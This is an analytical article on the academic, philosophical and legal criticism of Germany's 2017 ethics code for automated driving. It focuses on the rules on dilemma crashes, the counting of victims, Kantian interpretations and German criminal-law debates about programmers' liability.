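# Academic reception and criticism of Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving

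## What the code says about unavoidable crashes and how its authors explained it

Germany's ethics code for automated driving is a set of twenty rules for cars that can drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles and the road network. A fourteen-member commission wrote it for the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt. Dobrindt and the commission's chairman, Udo Di Fabio, presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering. The rules were advisory, and parliament did not pass a statute on autonomous driving until 2021.

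Most of the code deals with licensing, liability, data and the handover of control between driver and machine. The academic dispute is mainly about a few sentences on unavoidable crashes. The question is whether a manufacturer may program a car to injure fewer people if that sometimes means injuring someone who would otherwise have been safe.

Di Fabio is a professor of public law at Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the motorists' club ADAC and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The full list is in the commission's 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, published by the ministry (BMVI). Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, led the working group on unavoidable harm. The commission first met in September 2016,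 and in January 2017 it heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations.

### The basic concepts

A dilemma situation is a crash in which every available manoeuvre causes serious harm of a comparable kind. A car faces one if it must hit one of two pedestrians, but not if it could hit a hedge instead. The usual model is the trolley case, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. German criminal lawyers call it the *Weichensteller-Fall* (pointsman case), and the commission cites a 1951 article by Welzel for it.

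Utilitarians judge acts or rules by the total good and harm they produce, so they will normally divert the trolley. Deontologists such as Kant hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023), a thesis on formal argumentation, gives a self-driving car example in which the deontological position rests on the difference between killing and letting die, so saving the most people could be worse than doing nothing.

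The commission concentrated on cars that can do all the driving, at least in defined conditions. It knew that nobody had yet built such cars, and it conceded that no existing system could predict the results of a crash as reliably as the textbook cases assume.

### Rules 2, 5, 7 and 8

In rule 2 the commission puts the protection of people first and allows automated driving to be licensed only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The rule does not judge utilitarianism as a moral theory, though the official English may suggest that it does by giving the protection of individuals precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". The German text, BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), uses *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, considerations of usefulness, and *Menschen*, people, which the translator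 rendered as "individuals". If anything, a utilitarian would welcome a licensing test that compares amounts of harm.

Rule 5 aims to prevent dilemma situations from arising at all. Engineers should use every means available, from better brakes and sensors to restricting cars to traffic environments they can handle, and should program the cars to drive defensively and spare vulnerable road users. The commission defines a dilemma as a choice between two evils that are *nicht abwägungsfähig*, not capable of being weighed ("no trade-off" in the English). Read strictly, this definition could rule out weighing five deaths against one, though Rule 9 suggests that the commission did not mean to go that far.

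Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires software to accept damage to animals or property where this prevents injury to people. The commission had doubts even about this rule, because damage to property could indirectly harm people, for example if a road tanker spilled its load or a metropolitan region lost power. It kept the rule because it preferred a workable rule that prevents most accidents to a better one that engineers cannot yet implement.

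Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, "such as a decision between one human life and another". The German wording, *Leben gegen Leben* ("life against life"), specifies no number on either side, so the rule also covers a choice between one life and five. Because these decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, the commission concludes that they are *nicht eindeutig normierbar*, meaning that nobody can lay down an unambiguous norm for them. (The English "clearly standardized" suggests a technical standard.) It also concludes that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt, which is a weaker claim than a ban on programming them.

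The commission draws on German criminal law, which separates the wrongness of an act from the guilt of the person who does it. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable. The court judges after the event and considers the special circumstances of the case, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance and in general terms. The commission thinks that such verdicts cannot readily be turned into general instructions for a programmer to follow. For this reason it wanted an independent public agency to collect and process the lessons of accidents involving automated vehicles.

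### Rule 9, sentence by sentence

Rule 9 has four sentences in German, and the official English follows them closely.

The code's rule on unavoidable accidents begins by strictly prohibiting any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution). A car may not, for example, be programmed to spare a child rather than a pensioner. The German word for "distinction" here is *Qualifizierung*, so the rule prohibits grading people by these features, and the report contains no exception to this.

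The next sentence bans offsetting victims against one another. *Aufrechnung* is the ordinary German word for setting one debt off against another, and it suggests a ledger in which some people's survival cancels other people's deaths. This sentence lacks the word "strictly", which appears in the one before it, but the explanation later in the report is as firm as anything in the document.

After such a ban, the third sentence needs explaining: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." General programming means a rule for all crashes, fixed before anyone knows who will be in them. The German word for "personal injuries", *Personenschäden*, means harm to persons and includes deaths, which the English can obscure. The word for "justifiable", *vertretbar*, is closer to "defensible" than to "justified"; it describes a position that a reasonable person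 can hold, without ruling out others. The commission therefore tentatively permits such programming, but the rule does not require it.

Last, those who take part in generating mobility risks must not sacrifice *Unbeteiligte*, non-involved parties. The commission does not say exactly who these are. A person asleep in a house by the road presumably qualifies, but a pedestrian at a crossing or a cyclist is harder to classify. Section 1.7 of the report explains that car users need not always rank behind *Unbeteiligte*, but the English translation there calls them "innocent parties", which suggests a test of fault that the German lacks. The rule and this explanation are only loosely compatible. A car's occupants do not have to sacrifice their own lives for anyone, but they may not save themselves by sacrificing non-involved parties.

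The relationship between the permission and the bans was open to interpretation from the start. In the action plan it sent to parliament that August, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2017) wrote that general programming could be defensible only within the "narrow conditions" set by the bans on grading people, on offsetting and on sacrificing the non-involved. It also promised a binding legal framework for the programming of cars. The principles it listed for that framework were to avoid such situations where possible, to put people before property, and to draw no distinctions by personal features; they did not include reducing the number of victims.

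### The commission's reasons

The commission explains rule 9 in section 1.6 of the report. In the section's heading, it rejects the selection of humans and the offsetting of victims but affirms a principle of damage minimisation. It begins with constitutional law, arguing that a modern constitutional state normally weighs interests against each other and resorts to absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases. Its examples are torture and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on the Aviation Security Act.

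Parliament had passed that act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also followed an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else would avert the danger. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged it, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

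The court declared the section void on two grounds. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, did not allow the federation to deploy the armed forces with military weapons in what was legally disaster relief. Shooting down a plane with innocent passengers and crew on board would also violate their right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1), because the state would be treating them as "mere objects" of an operation to rescue others.

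The Federal Constitutional Court considered it irrelevant that the passengers would probably have died anyway. The constitution protects life regardless of how much of it remains, and people on the ground could rarely be certain that the passengers had no chance of survival. The state's duty to protect people in the target area did not justify shooting down the plane either, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means. Shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers would not have violated human dignity. The court did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who ordered a plane shot down despite the passengers aboard.

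The commission notes that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but thinks lawmakers should observe it. (Di Fabio was not among the eight judges who signed the judgment.) The commission then argues that general programming is different because nobody knows who will be injured or killed when a programmer writes the rule, whereas in a trolley case the victims are already fixed. A program that preferred property damage to injury, injury to death, and the fewest possible injured or dead could be compatible with Article 1(1), but only if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone could identify the people it later kills, such a program would have been in their interest too. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

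The argument depends on how likely each person is to be in the smaller group. If a car must kill either one person or five, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one standing alone, then before the crash a rule of hitting the one gives each of them a one-in-six chance of dying. The opposite rule raises that chance to five in six, so all six would choose the first. But if some people, such as motorcyclists, usually travel alone and so tend to be in the smaller group, the rule helps them less than it helps bus passengers, or even makes them worse off, and the commission's condition fails.

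Being general does not distinguish the program from the Aviation Security Act either. The Act was also a general rule, and the people who challenged it were frequent flyers, none of them aboard a hijacked plane. A real difference is that the minister would have given the order with a particular aircraft in view, while the programmer decides long before the crash. Much depends on whether that difference in timing is enough to treat the two cases differently.

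The commission refuses to infer from this that lives may be offset against each other in an emergency, or that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classes every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, and holds that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others, even when there is no other way to save them.

The commission does not hold manufacturers liable for every death, though this would seem to follow. It compares such deaths to one caused by an airbag that inflates when it shouldn't. That death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected of it to minimise such risks. The commission seems to think that a company may install software that lowers everyone's risk, but that no one may tell the relatives of a person the software kills that the death was right because others lived. Critics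 doubt that this position is stable, and some argue that rules 8 and 9 conflict.

In section 1.6, the commission also writes that things may be different if several lives are already in immediate danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. It would then "appear reasonable to demand" the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people. The commission gives no example, but one might be a car that is sliding towards three people and can still steer to hit only one of them, as opposed to a car that swerves onto the pavement and kills a bystander. The German word translated as "reasonable" is again *vertretbar*, the word used in rule 9, so German readers can see a link between the two passages that is lost in translation. The members could not fully agree on such cases and asked for further research.

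### Christoph Lütge's account

One member, Christoph Lütge, professor of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), explained the code to an academic audience in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a commentary published in *Philosophy & Technology* three months after the report. He aimed to present the main topics of the rules and the discussions behind them, and the paper is best read as an insider's account. Lütge stresses how unusual it was for a broad committee of independent experts to produce an ethics code before regulation. Two of the fourteen members, however, worked for carmakers.

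Lütge was more concrete in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, TUM. Asked about a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop, with a child suddenly ahead and no room to stop, he answered that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver and that "the only option is to brake as effectively as possible." The commission's report describes a similar case, with several children on a hillside road, but gives no such answer. There the commission worries that a programmer's choice, even the ethically correct one, would be someone else's decision about the driver's life. Lütge's answer is consistent with that worry. However, a car that brakes and stays on course may still kill the child, and its programmers know this in advance, which he does not discuss.

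He was less restrictive about considering the number of casualties. He said the commission had debated the point at length and concluded that "one can justify a reduction in the number of casualties". He answered the objection that the Constitutional Court had forbidden exactly this with the argument of section 1.6, that a hijacked plane holds real people whom we can identify, while general programming does not pick out its victims beforehand.

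Lütge added that the severity of injuries counts as well as their number, so a car that could merely graze several people should not kill one person instead. This is a useful correction to rule 9, because a program that literally minimised the number of personal injuries would kill the one person. Section 1.6 supports Lütge's reading, since it ranks injury as preferable to death.

The interviewer also pressed him on the thousands of cases between these extremes, where one manufacturer might choose one outcome and a competitor another. Lütge wanted a neutral body to keep a catalogue of scenarios with generally accepted standards, and perhaps to test vehicles before they go on sale. Rule 18 of the code contains a similar proposal for self-learning systems, and the German government took up the idea of a catalogue in its action plan. Such a body would at least make the answers uniform, but it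 would still have to decide what the standard should be when one life is set against several.

By 2020 Lütge's position had become a little firmer. In *An Introduction To Ethics In Robotics And AI*, Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and colleagues (2020) repeat the ban on offsetting, the comparison with vaccination and the point about unknown victims. But they also write that in some complicated situations, where the probabilities of injury differ between the people at risk, it "would not be ethical to forego the opportunity" to reduce the overall harm. Rule 9 says only that such programming may be defensible, whereas they say that omitting it can be unethical. They argue against ranking the driver last on the grounds that nobody would buy such a car, whereas the commission had appealed to human dignity. They also raise a possibility that the code does not mention. Since cars already register how many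 seats are occupied, two cars about to collide could negotiate by radio and give priority to the one carrying more passengers. They leave it to society to decide whether that would be desirable.

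## Philosophical criticism of the rules: consistency, numbers and Kantian ethics

Lütge's view that a car may take the number of casualties into account rests on rule 9. In that rule the commission sets several norms for unavoidable accidents, although in rule 8 it holds that nobody can set an unambiguous norm for a genuine dilemma. Whether the two rules contradict each other depends on which situations each one covers.

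### Do rules 8 and 9 conflict?

The rules arguably contradict each other. A genuine dilemma is a kind of unavoidable accident, so rule 9 applies to it. The commission thinks a program that always takes the path with the fewest casualties may be defensible, and such a program gives a definite answer in every dilemma where the numbers differ. But if unambiguous norms for dilemmas are impossible, no such program should exist.

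The commission adds to the difficulty by also writing in rule 8 that engineers cannot standardise a "complex or intuitive" assessment of an accident's impacts so that it replaces the decision of a responsible driver. Yet a car that is supposed to injure fewer people has to make some assessment of this kind, since it must count the people on each path and estimate what will happen to them. Predicting injuries is probably "complex", even if counting people might not be.

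The German government took both rules to be about the same events. In its action plan, it presented the bans in rule 9 as the commission's findings on dilemma situations, meaning situations where injury to people is unavoidable or at least possible.

One way to reconcile rules 8 and 9 is to confine rule 8 to choices between lives and apply rule 9 to lesser injuries. The English phrase "personal injuries" supports this reading, but section 1.6 of the BMVI report is incompatible with it. That section describes a program that minimizes the number of people "injured or killed", and the commission calls those the program harms *Geopferte*, people who have been sacrificed. Rule 8 also gives a choice between one life and another only as an example of a genuine dilemma.

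A more promising reading is that rule 9 excludes certain reasons without dictating a choice. Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old pedestrian or a 70-year-old one. The choice must not depend on age, but the car would comply whether it braked in its lane, chose at random or always swerved left. The permission to reduce the number of injuries does not require a particular choice either, since a manufacturer is free to ignore it.

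The last sentence of rule 9 is harder to reconcile with rule 8. It forbids a car from steering into someone who has no part in the traffic, even if that is the only way to save its passenger. Rule 9 therefore decides a case of one life against another. The commission could reply that this case is not a genuine dilemma because a norm decides it, but then rule 8 would be true by definition and programmers would learn nothing from it.

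Rule 9 might instead be about policies, and rule 8 about single decisions. This reading fits the text best, because rule 9's permission is for "general" programming, and rule 8 contrasts a court's verdict after the event with an appraisal in advance. Lütge relied on the same distinction in his interview with TUM.

However, the commission expressly includes programming in rule 8. It is also unclear what would count as a single decision for a car. A human driver who has a policy can still make a new decision when a crash is imminent, whereas a car with fixed software carries out the policy. If the policy is to hit the smaller group, the car cannot later refrain from offsetting victims.

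One could answer that the ban on offsetting concerns how courts and the public judge a death afterwards. Nobody could then call the death right, as in the commission's airbag comparison, but the car's program could stay as it is. This reading makes the rules consistent, but it also means that the ban no longer restricts what cars do, which the commission seems unlikely to have intended.

Perhaps the best defence is to read rule 8 more weakly. The commission kept rule 7 despite its doubts, and rule 9 could likewise be an imperfect rule for common cases. The same program can fit both descriptions, "not beyond ethical doubt" and "may be defensible". But the commission never explains rule 9 this way, and the sentence about replacing the driver's judgement is still awkward for this reading.

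The two rules also have different motivations. Rule 8 stems from the fear, set out in section 1.3, that a programmer will make life-and-death decisions that belong to the driver, while the permission in rule 9 is based on every road user's interest in a lower risk. A driverless car removes much of the fear behind rule 8, because it has no driver whose moral judgement the software would displace. The commission was also writing about such cars, but it kept the responsible driver as the standard of comparison.

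### How far numbers may count

Suppose a car is heading for three people and could swerve and instead hit one person standing apart from them. Section 1.6 can support three answers: the car may swerve if its program lowers everyone's risk equally, it must not sacrifice one person for several, and perhaps it should swerve if all four are already in danger.

These answers are compatible only if one can tell whether the person standing apart was already in danger, and the commission gives no test for this. A car that could reach any of the four within a second arguably endangers all of them. The third answer also refers to saving *Unschuldige* (innocent people), a word rule 9 does not use, so it may not cover three people who ran into the road against a red light. The members disagreed about such cases, which may be why their explanation of the rule seems to change from one paragraph to the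 next.

Schuster, a law professor at Würzburg, writes in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023) that it "(consciously)" remains unclear which situations the permission covers. He offers no evidence that the members intended this, but a compromise between people who disagreed would be similarly vague.

Hermann Winner, head of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt, commented on the code in *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, the Science Media Center's 2017 collection of first reactions. He found hardly any concrete guidelines for programming in the code and gave rule 8 as an example. He said technical experts had expected this, and he agreed with the commission that nobody can prescribe in advance an action that is correct in all cases. At least, he said, the commission regarded programming to reduce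 the number of injuries as permissible.

Winner's complaint is too broad if it covers all the rules on crashes. An engineer can program a car to accept damage to property before injury to people, and can leave age and gender out of the software. But he is right about choices between people. Section 1.6 does not explain how to compare a small chance of killing one person with a certainty of breaking two people's legs. A good forecast of who would die might also need features that rule 9 excludes, such as age, since an old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact.

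Raúl Rojas, who led a robotics centre at the Free University of Berlin, drew a different conclusion in the same collection. He welcomed the aim of preventing dilemmas, because he thought a computer should not weigh whether person A or person B becomes the victim. Winner and Rojas do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer who followed Rojas would probably not write the program that Winner considered permissible.

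In its action plan two months later, the government interpreted rule 9 more narrowly than Winner did. It put all the bans before the permission for programming that reduces the number of injuries, whereas in rule 9 the ban on sacrificing non-involved parties comes after that permission. The government also replaced the code's *kann* (can) with *könnte* (could), writing that such programming could be defensible provided that it stays within the bans.

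This order of priority is plausible, but it doesn't settle what offsetting means. If any program that hits one person to spare five counts as offsetting victims, the permission covers almost only cases in which the smaller harm falls on people who would have been hit anyway. If offsetting means something narrower, such as choosing among known individuals, the permission covers a great deal. The government did not choose between these meanings, but promised that research and discussion on dilemmas would continue.

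In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) discuss whether the later statute allows cars to factor in the number of people they might hit. They find it plausible that the statute follows a "Kantian perspective", and they cite the commission's view against offsetting lives as a reason. This use of the code is surprising from Lütge, who helped write it, given what he had told TUM. The paper does not mention the permission in rule 9 at this point. It concludes that developers and users need a clear statement, which should come from the public sector because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide.

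### Who counts as non-involved

The final sentence of rule 9 protects non-involved parties but does not define them, and researchers have interpreted the term differently. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, an experimental study from 2018, equates the people the commission protects with innocent bystanders, "and thus people on the sidewalk". *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a 2022 study of public attitudes, takes rule 9 to mean that driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants.

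These readings give different results in ordinary cases. For example, three people might be crossing the road, with one person on the pavement and a car whose occupants are safe whatever happens. If the rule protects people on the pavement, the car must not swerve. If it only stops occupants from saving themselves at the expense of pedestrians, it does not apply here. The second reading would, however, protect a pedestrian crossing the road from being sacrificed to save the occupants, which the first might not.

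Schuster also appeals to fault. He thinks it unfair for a lone, uninvolved person who has done nothing wrong to suffer for someone else's risky misconduct, for example when a drunken group runs across the street. The principle is attractive, but fault is different from involvement, since a careful cyclist takes part in traffic and has done nothing wrong.

The undefined term causes more trouble in section 1.7, where the commission defends self-protection but repeats the ban on sacrificing the non-involved. For a human driver, one can reconcile the two by distinguishing steering into a bystander from failing to steer away. The distinction is harder to apply to an automated car, because the software sets the path in both cases.

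Suppose a car's brakes fail on a bend, and it can either hit a wall, killing its passenger, or hit a bus shelter, killing someone waiting there. Heading for the shelter could count as sacrificing the person waiting, or only as declining to sacrifice the passenger. Deciding which requires some path that counts as the car's natural course, and the commission doesn't supply one. Schuster similarly argues that it isn't clear what "straight ahead" means on a bend.

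### The equal-risk condition in numbers

The invented figures below make it easier to assess the commission's condition that a program must have "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure".

A town has 1,000 inhabitants. Ten times a year, a car is about to kill three people walking together but could swerve and kill a lone walker instead. Thirty people die each year if the cars stay on course, and ten die if they swerve. The table shows the yearly risk for three patterns of walking.

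| Who walks where | People | Cars stay on course | Cars swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to be in any position | All 1,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 people supply a fifth of the lone walkers and a tenth of those in groups | The 100 | 3% | 2% |
| | The other 900 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 100 people always walk alone and 900 always in groups | The 100 | 0% | 10% |
| | The other 900 | 3.3% | 0% |

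The condition holds with the first pattern. Nobody knows who will die and everyone's risk falls by two percentage points, so each inhabitant has a selfish reason to want cars that swerve.

The condition clearly fails with the last pattern. Swerving still saves twenty lives a year, but the loners' risk rises from zero to one in ten, while everybody else becomes perfectly safe. The condition fails even though the programmer cannot name the ten loners who will die. This matters for the commission's argument, which relies heavily on the victims being unknown. Schuster similarly stresses that one can hardly foresee whether a given person will be the lone pedestrian or part of the group. That may be true of most individuals, but a programmer can know that some kinds of people are much more likely than others to be alone.

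The middle pattern is probably the most realistic, and the commission's wording doesn't make clear whether it is acceptable. Everyone gains, but the loners' risk falls by one percentage point and the others' by about two. The program fails if "in equal measure" is read literally, but passes if it is enough that everyone is better off.

Suppose a person has a chance *q* of being in the threatened group in any one crash, and a chance *p* of being the lone walker. With ten crashes a year, swerving lowers that person's yearly risk by 10(*q* − *p*). Everyone benefits if *q* is larger than *p* for each person, but they benefit equally only if the difference is also the same for all. The commission's comparison with vaccination supports requiring only that everyone benefit, since a vaccine does not benefit everyone equally, but its wording supports requiring equal benefit.

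The commission also does not specify the baseline. The table compares cars that swerve with otherwise identical cars that do not, but one could instead compare them with human drivers. If human drivers had been killing 15% of loners a year, automated cars that swerve would make even loners safer, and the condition would hold on its weaker reading. It is doubtful that this should satisfy the loners, who could have had the safer cars without the swerving.

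Winner remarks that one can only judge afterwards whether algorithms have disadvantaged groups of victims. This applies to the equal-risk condition, which nobody can check by reading the program alone because it depends on who uses the roads and how. A regulator would need accident data broken down by type of road user, which the public agency proposed in rule 8 could collect.

### Is the code Kantian?

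A utilitarian would accept the swerving cars in all three patterns, because they always reduce deaths from thirty to ten. The commission's condition gives each person something like a veto, which is not a utilitarian idea. This might seem to support the Prague philosopher Miroslav Vacura's view that the code rests on Kantian, deontological ethics without declaring it, and treats utility as secondary. He argues this in *Etické otázky provozu autonomních vozidel ve středoevropském kontextu*, a Czech paper on the ethics of autonomous vehicles in Central Europe. He wants the code's ethical basis made explicit because people's acceptance of the whole code may depend on it.

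Vacura concentrates on the first four rules. He regards the principle of personal autonomy in rule 1 as an evident sign of the code's Kantian background, since autonomy is a central concept in Kant. He concedes, however, that the rule links autonomy only to responsibility and does not use Kant's own meaning, obedience to laws one gives oneself. He reads rule 2 as treating the person as an absolute value, an end in itself, and concludes that even a minimal risk may not be traded for a benefit. He interprets the priority of human life in rule 7 similarly.

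Some of this evidence is weaker in the German text. "Personal autonomy" in rule 1 translates *Privatautonomie*, the usual term in German private law for people's freedom to arrange their own legal affairs. The word "utilitarian" in rule 2 comes from the translator. Rule 2 also cannot exclude every trade-off between risk and benefit, because rule 3 allows automated driving despite unavoidable residual risks if the overall balance is positive. Vacura discusses rule 3 but does not explain how it fits with an absolute limit.

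Vacura's view has better support outside the rules he examines most closely. In section 1.3 of the BMVI report, the commission refers to Kantian ethics by name when it asks whether technology may take existential decisions in advance. It calls the individual "sacrosanct" in section 1.6, and in rule 6 it warns against degrading people to mere elements of a network. The commission therefore said more about Kant than Vacura suggests, though it did not derive the rules from Kant's theory.

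Much of the code nevertheless aims at reducing harm. The licensing test in rule 2 compares amounts of harm, rule 6 raises a possible duty to introduce safer systems, and rule 7 requires legally protected interests to be balanced. In section 1.2 the commission finds that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, the benefits of autonomous driving at first sight outweigh its risks. In section 8 it accepts society's dependence on systems that hackers could attack, again on utilitarian grounds, as long as the risks are low. The German text does use the word *utilitaristisch* here.

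Vacura gives the example of automatic braking for pedestrians, which may slightly injure a car's passengers when the car stops suddenly. He thinks the balance of risks is still positive because the injuries it prevents are more frequent and more serious. That seems right, but it means that rule 2 allows some people to bear an extra risk for the greater benefit of others, which is hard to reconcile with Kantian ethics.

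"Deontological" therefore describes the code's limits better than its aims. The commission wants to reduce harm, but it rules out some means of doing so, such as grading people, sacrificing uninvolved people or forcing everyone into automated cars. Philosophers often call any theory with such limits deontological, and in this broad sense Vacura's label is defensible. It is misleading if it is taken to mean that consequences matter only when no duty applies. The label also doesn't settle the dispute about numbers, which is about where the limit lies.

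Vacura's other main criticism concerns Rule 2, which excludes a system that is exactly as safe as a human driver. He argues that such a car could be some disabled people's only realistic hope of travelling independently. He adds that a German ban could slow development and so affect disabled travellers in other countries, because Germany is a major centre of the car industry. He proposes licensing systems with a neutral balance of risks if they bring considerable other benefits.

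This is a fair reading of rule 2. The commission knew about the mobility benefit, since it lists greater mobility among the purposes in rule 1 and mentions the inclusion of people with reduced mobility in section 1.2. But it did not let that benefit make up for the lack of a safety gain. Vacura acknowledges that his amendment would move the code towards utilitarianism, which again suggests that he objects to the narrow range of benefits counted in rule 2.

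The amendment needs a clearer definition of "neutral". A car that is as safe per kilometre as a human driver will still cause additional injuries if it makes new journeys possible, and some of the victims will be people who gain nothing from those journeys. If "neutral" refers to the total number of injuries, the amendment will seldom help the people Vacura has in mind. If it refers to the risk per kilometre, the amendment will help them, but other road users will have to accept somewhat more danger for the sake of these people's mobility, as they already do whenever another person gets a driving licence.

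## Legal criticism: human dignity, criminal law and the 2021 Act

The commission did not settle whether programmers could face prosecution when a car kills someone, which a manufacturer relying on the permission in rule 9 needs to know. In rule 8 it wrote that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but perhaps not culpably. The distinction between unlawfulness and culpability comes from an old debate about human decisions, and lawyers disagree about how much of that debate applies to software.

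### Unlawful and culpable killing

German criminal lawyers ask whether an act meets the statutory definition of an offence, whether it was wrongful, and whether the person who committed it was culpable. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act in an emergency is not wrongful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. Under section 35, the act remains wrongful, but the law excuses a person who acted to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone close to them.

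Schuster explains that a railwayman who diverts a runaway train into a flock of sheep has a justification, while a shipwrecked man who kills another to get the only plank has at most an excuse. The difference matters because victims may defend themselves against a wrongful attack even if the attacker has an excuse.

The jurist Josef Kohler applied the problem to motoring as early as 1915. In his example, a driver can no longer stop in time but can still steer, and there are people ahead, to the left and to the right, so he will kill someone whatever he does. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for killing A if B or C would have died had he kept going straight, and he answered "certainly not".

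In Hans Welzel's 1951 example, a runaway goods wagon races towards a passenger train standing in a station. A railway official diverts the wagon into a siding, where, as he expected, it kills three workers. Section 34 does not justify his act, because on the usual German view no number of lives outweighs another life. Section 35 does not excuse it either if the passengers are strangers to him. Welzel therefore argued for an unwritten excuse.

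The Trier law professor von Ungern-Sternberg recounts in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019) that Welzel used his example to argue that doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" killings should go unpunished. The doctors claimed to have saved many patients by selecting a few to die. Schuster adds that in many cases these supposed dilemmas turned out to be lies.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the railway official deserves the excuse, and even about which view prevails. Schuster reports that most academics would grant it. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the prevailing view is probably that the excuse applies only if death already threatened both the workers and the passengers, making them a "community of danger". The commission was therefore prudent to write only that such a driver would "not necessarily" be culpable.

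Both examples are poor guides for a manufacturer. Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish one person after the event, whereas a legislator or an ethics commission has to decide in advance how thousands of cars should behave. An engineer cannot work out what to build from the fact that a desperate driver does not deserve prison. The commission made much the same point in rule 8, yet elsewhere in its report it treated Welzel's case as the legal version of the trolley problem.

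However, this objection does not help the programmer much. The excuse depends on the distress of someone who must choose within seconds, and a programmer feels no such pressure. If steering into the smaller group is unlawful for a driver and remains unlawful when programmed in advance, the programmer is worse off than the driver and could face a charge of manslaughter.

### May a programmer count victims?

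The criminal lawyer Jan Joerden defends this strict view in Hilgendorf's collection *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017). The book came out a few months before the code, but its contributors were already arguing about the reasons the commission would give for rule 9.

Joerden imagines a car carrying five people that rolls out of a garage exit into the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car cannot stop in time, but it could swerve onto the pavement, where it would kill a child who is playing. In his view, the only lawful program keeps the self-driving car on the road, and the five die. He argues that five lives do not outweigh one. This premise alone would leave the programmer free to choose, since neither outcome would be worse, so he adds that the duty not to kill takes priority over the duty to rescue.

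He also rejects a random choice between the two manoeuvres, because one of them is unlawful. He compares such a choice to letting chance decide whether a car drives through town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour.

In 2015 the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued, as the commission later did, that a programmer does not know the victims and that such programming resembles vaccination. Joerden replies that a person who plants a time bomb commits an intentional killing without knowing who will be passing when it explodes. He adds that nobody programs a vaccine to kill someone under defined conditions so that others survive.

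The time bomb example shows that ignorance of the victim's identity is no defence. But the comparison is incomplete, because a bomb endangers everyone who passes, while the program that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have in mind lowers everyone's risk. Joerden's better reply is that criminal lawyers could take account of a lower overall risk only if parliament first created a justification for such programs, and that parliament would have to respect the aircraft judgment in doing so. He doubts that the ban on weighing lives can hold if a hijacked plane is heading for a nuclear power station, but he would keep it for the small differences in numbers of lives that occur in traffic.

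Schuster replied to Joerden in the same volume, openly taking the side of the new technology, and he still held the same position in 2023. He accepts that every life has equal value. But he argues that the usual solution to Welzel's case depends on two further principles that do not fit programming. The first is that killing is worse than letting die. A driver can leave the steering wheel alone, but a programmer acts even by writing "brake and do not steer". The second is that a person in a safe place, such as a worker on the siding, has a stronger claim than a person who can only hope for rescue. When the programmer writes the software, nobody is yet in either position.

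Schuster concludes that the programmer faces two conflicting prohibitions. He compares this to a mass panic in which someone pushed forward by the crowd must step on one of two fallen people. The law cannot demand the impossible, so it cannot condemn either step. Joerden had argued that prohibitions cannot conflict, because one can obey all of them by doing nothing. He had also pointed out that nobody has to write such software. Schuster concedes that programmers could refuse, but thinks refusing would gain nothing. In 2021, 2,562 people died on German roads, and human misconduct causes 88% of accidents.

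Schuster is right that a programmer cannot let events take their course. But this doesn't yet put the child and the five people in the car in the same position. Joerden could restate his principle in terms of what the car does, by saying that people on a pavement are safe from passing cars unless someone programs a car to go there. A programmer can know this without knowing who will be standing on the pavement.

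Programming a car for fatal crashes also raises the question of intent. Under German law a killing is intentional if the person considers a death possible and accepts it, and the programmer seems to meet this definition. Schuster answers with the doctrine of permitted risk, which covers dangers that society accepts as part of normal life. A seat belt can make the outcome worse in about 1% of accidents, yet the duty to wear one is lawful because it saves many more lives. In his view a program may also spare the greater number if it lowers each person's risk in advance. He would also consider how grave the danger is and who caused it. The requirement to lower each person's risk is close to the commission's equal-risk condition, so it has the same difficulty with people who usually travel alone.

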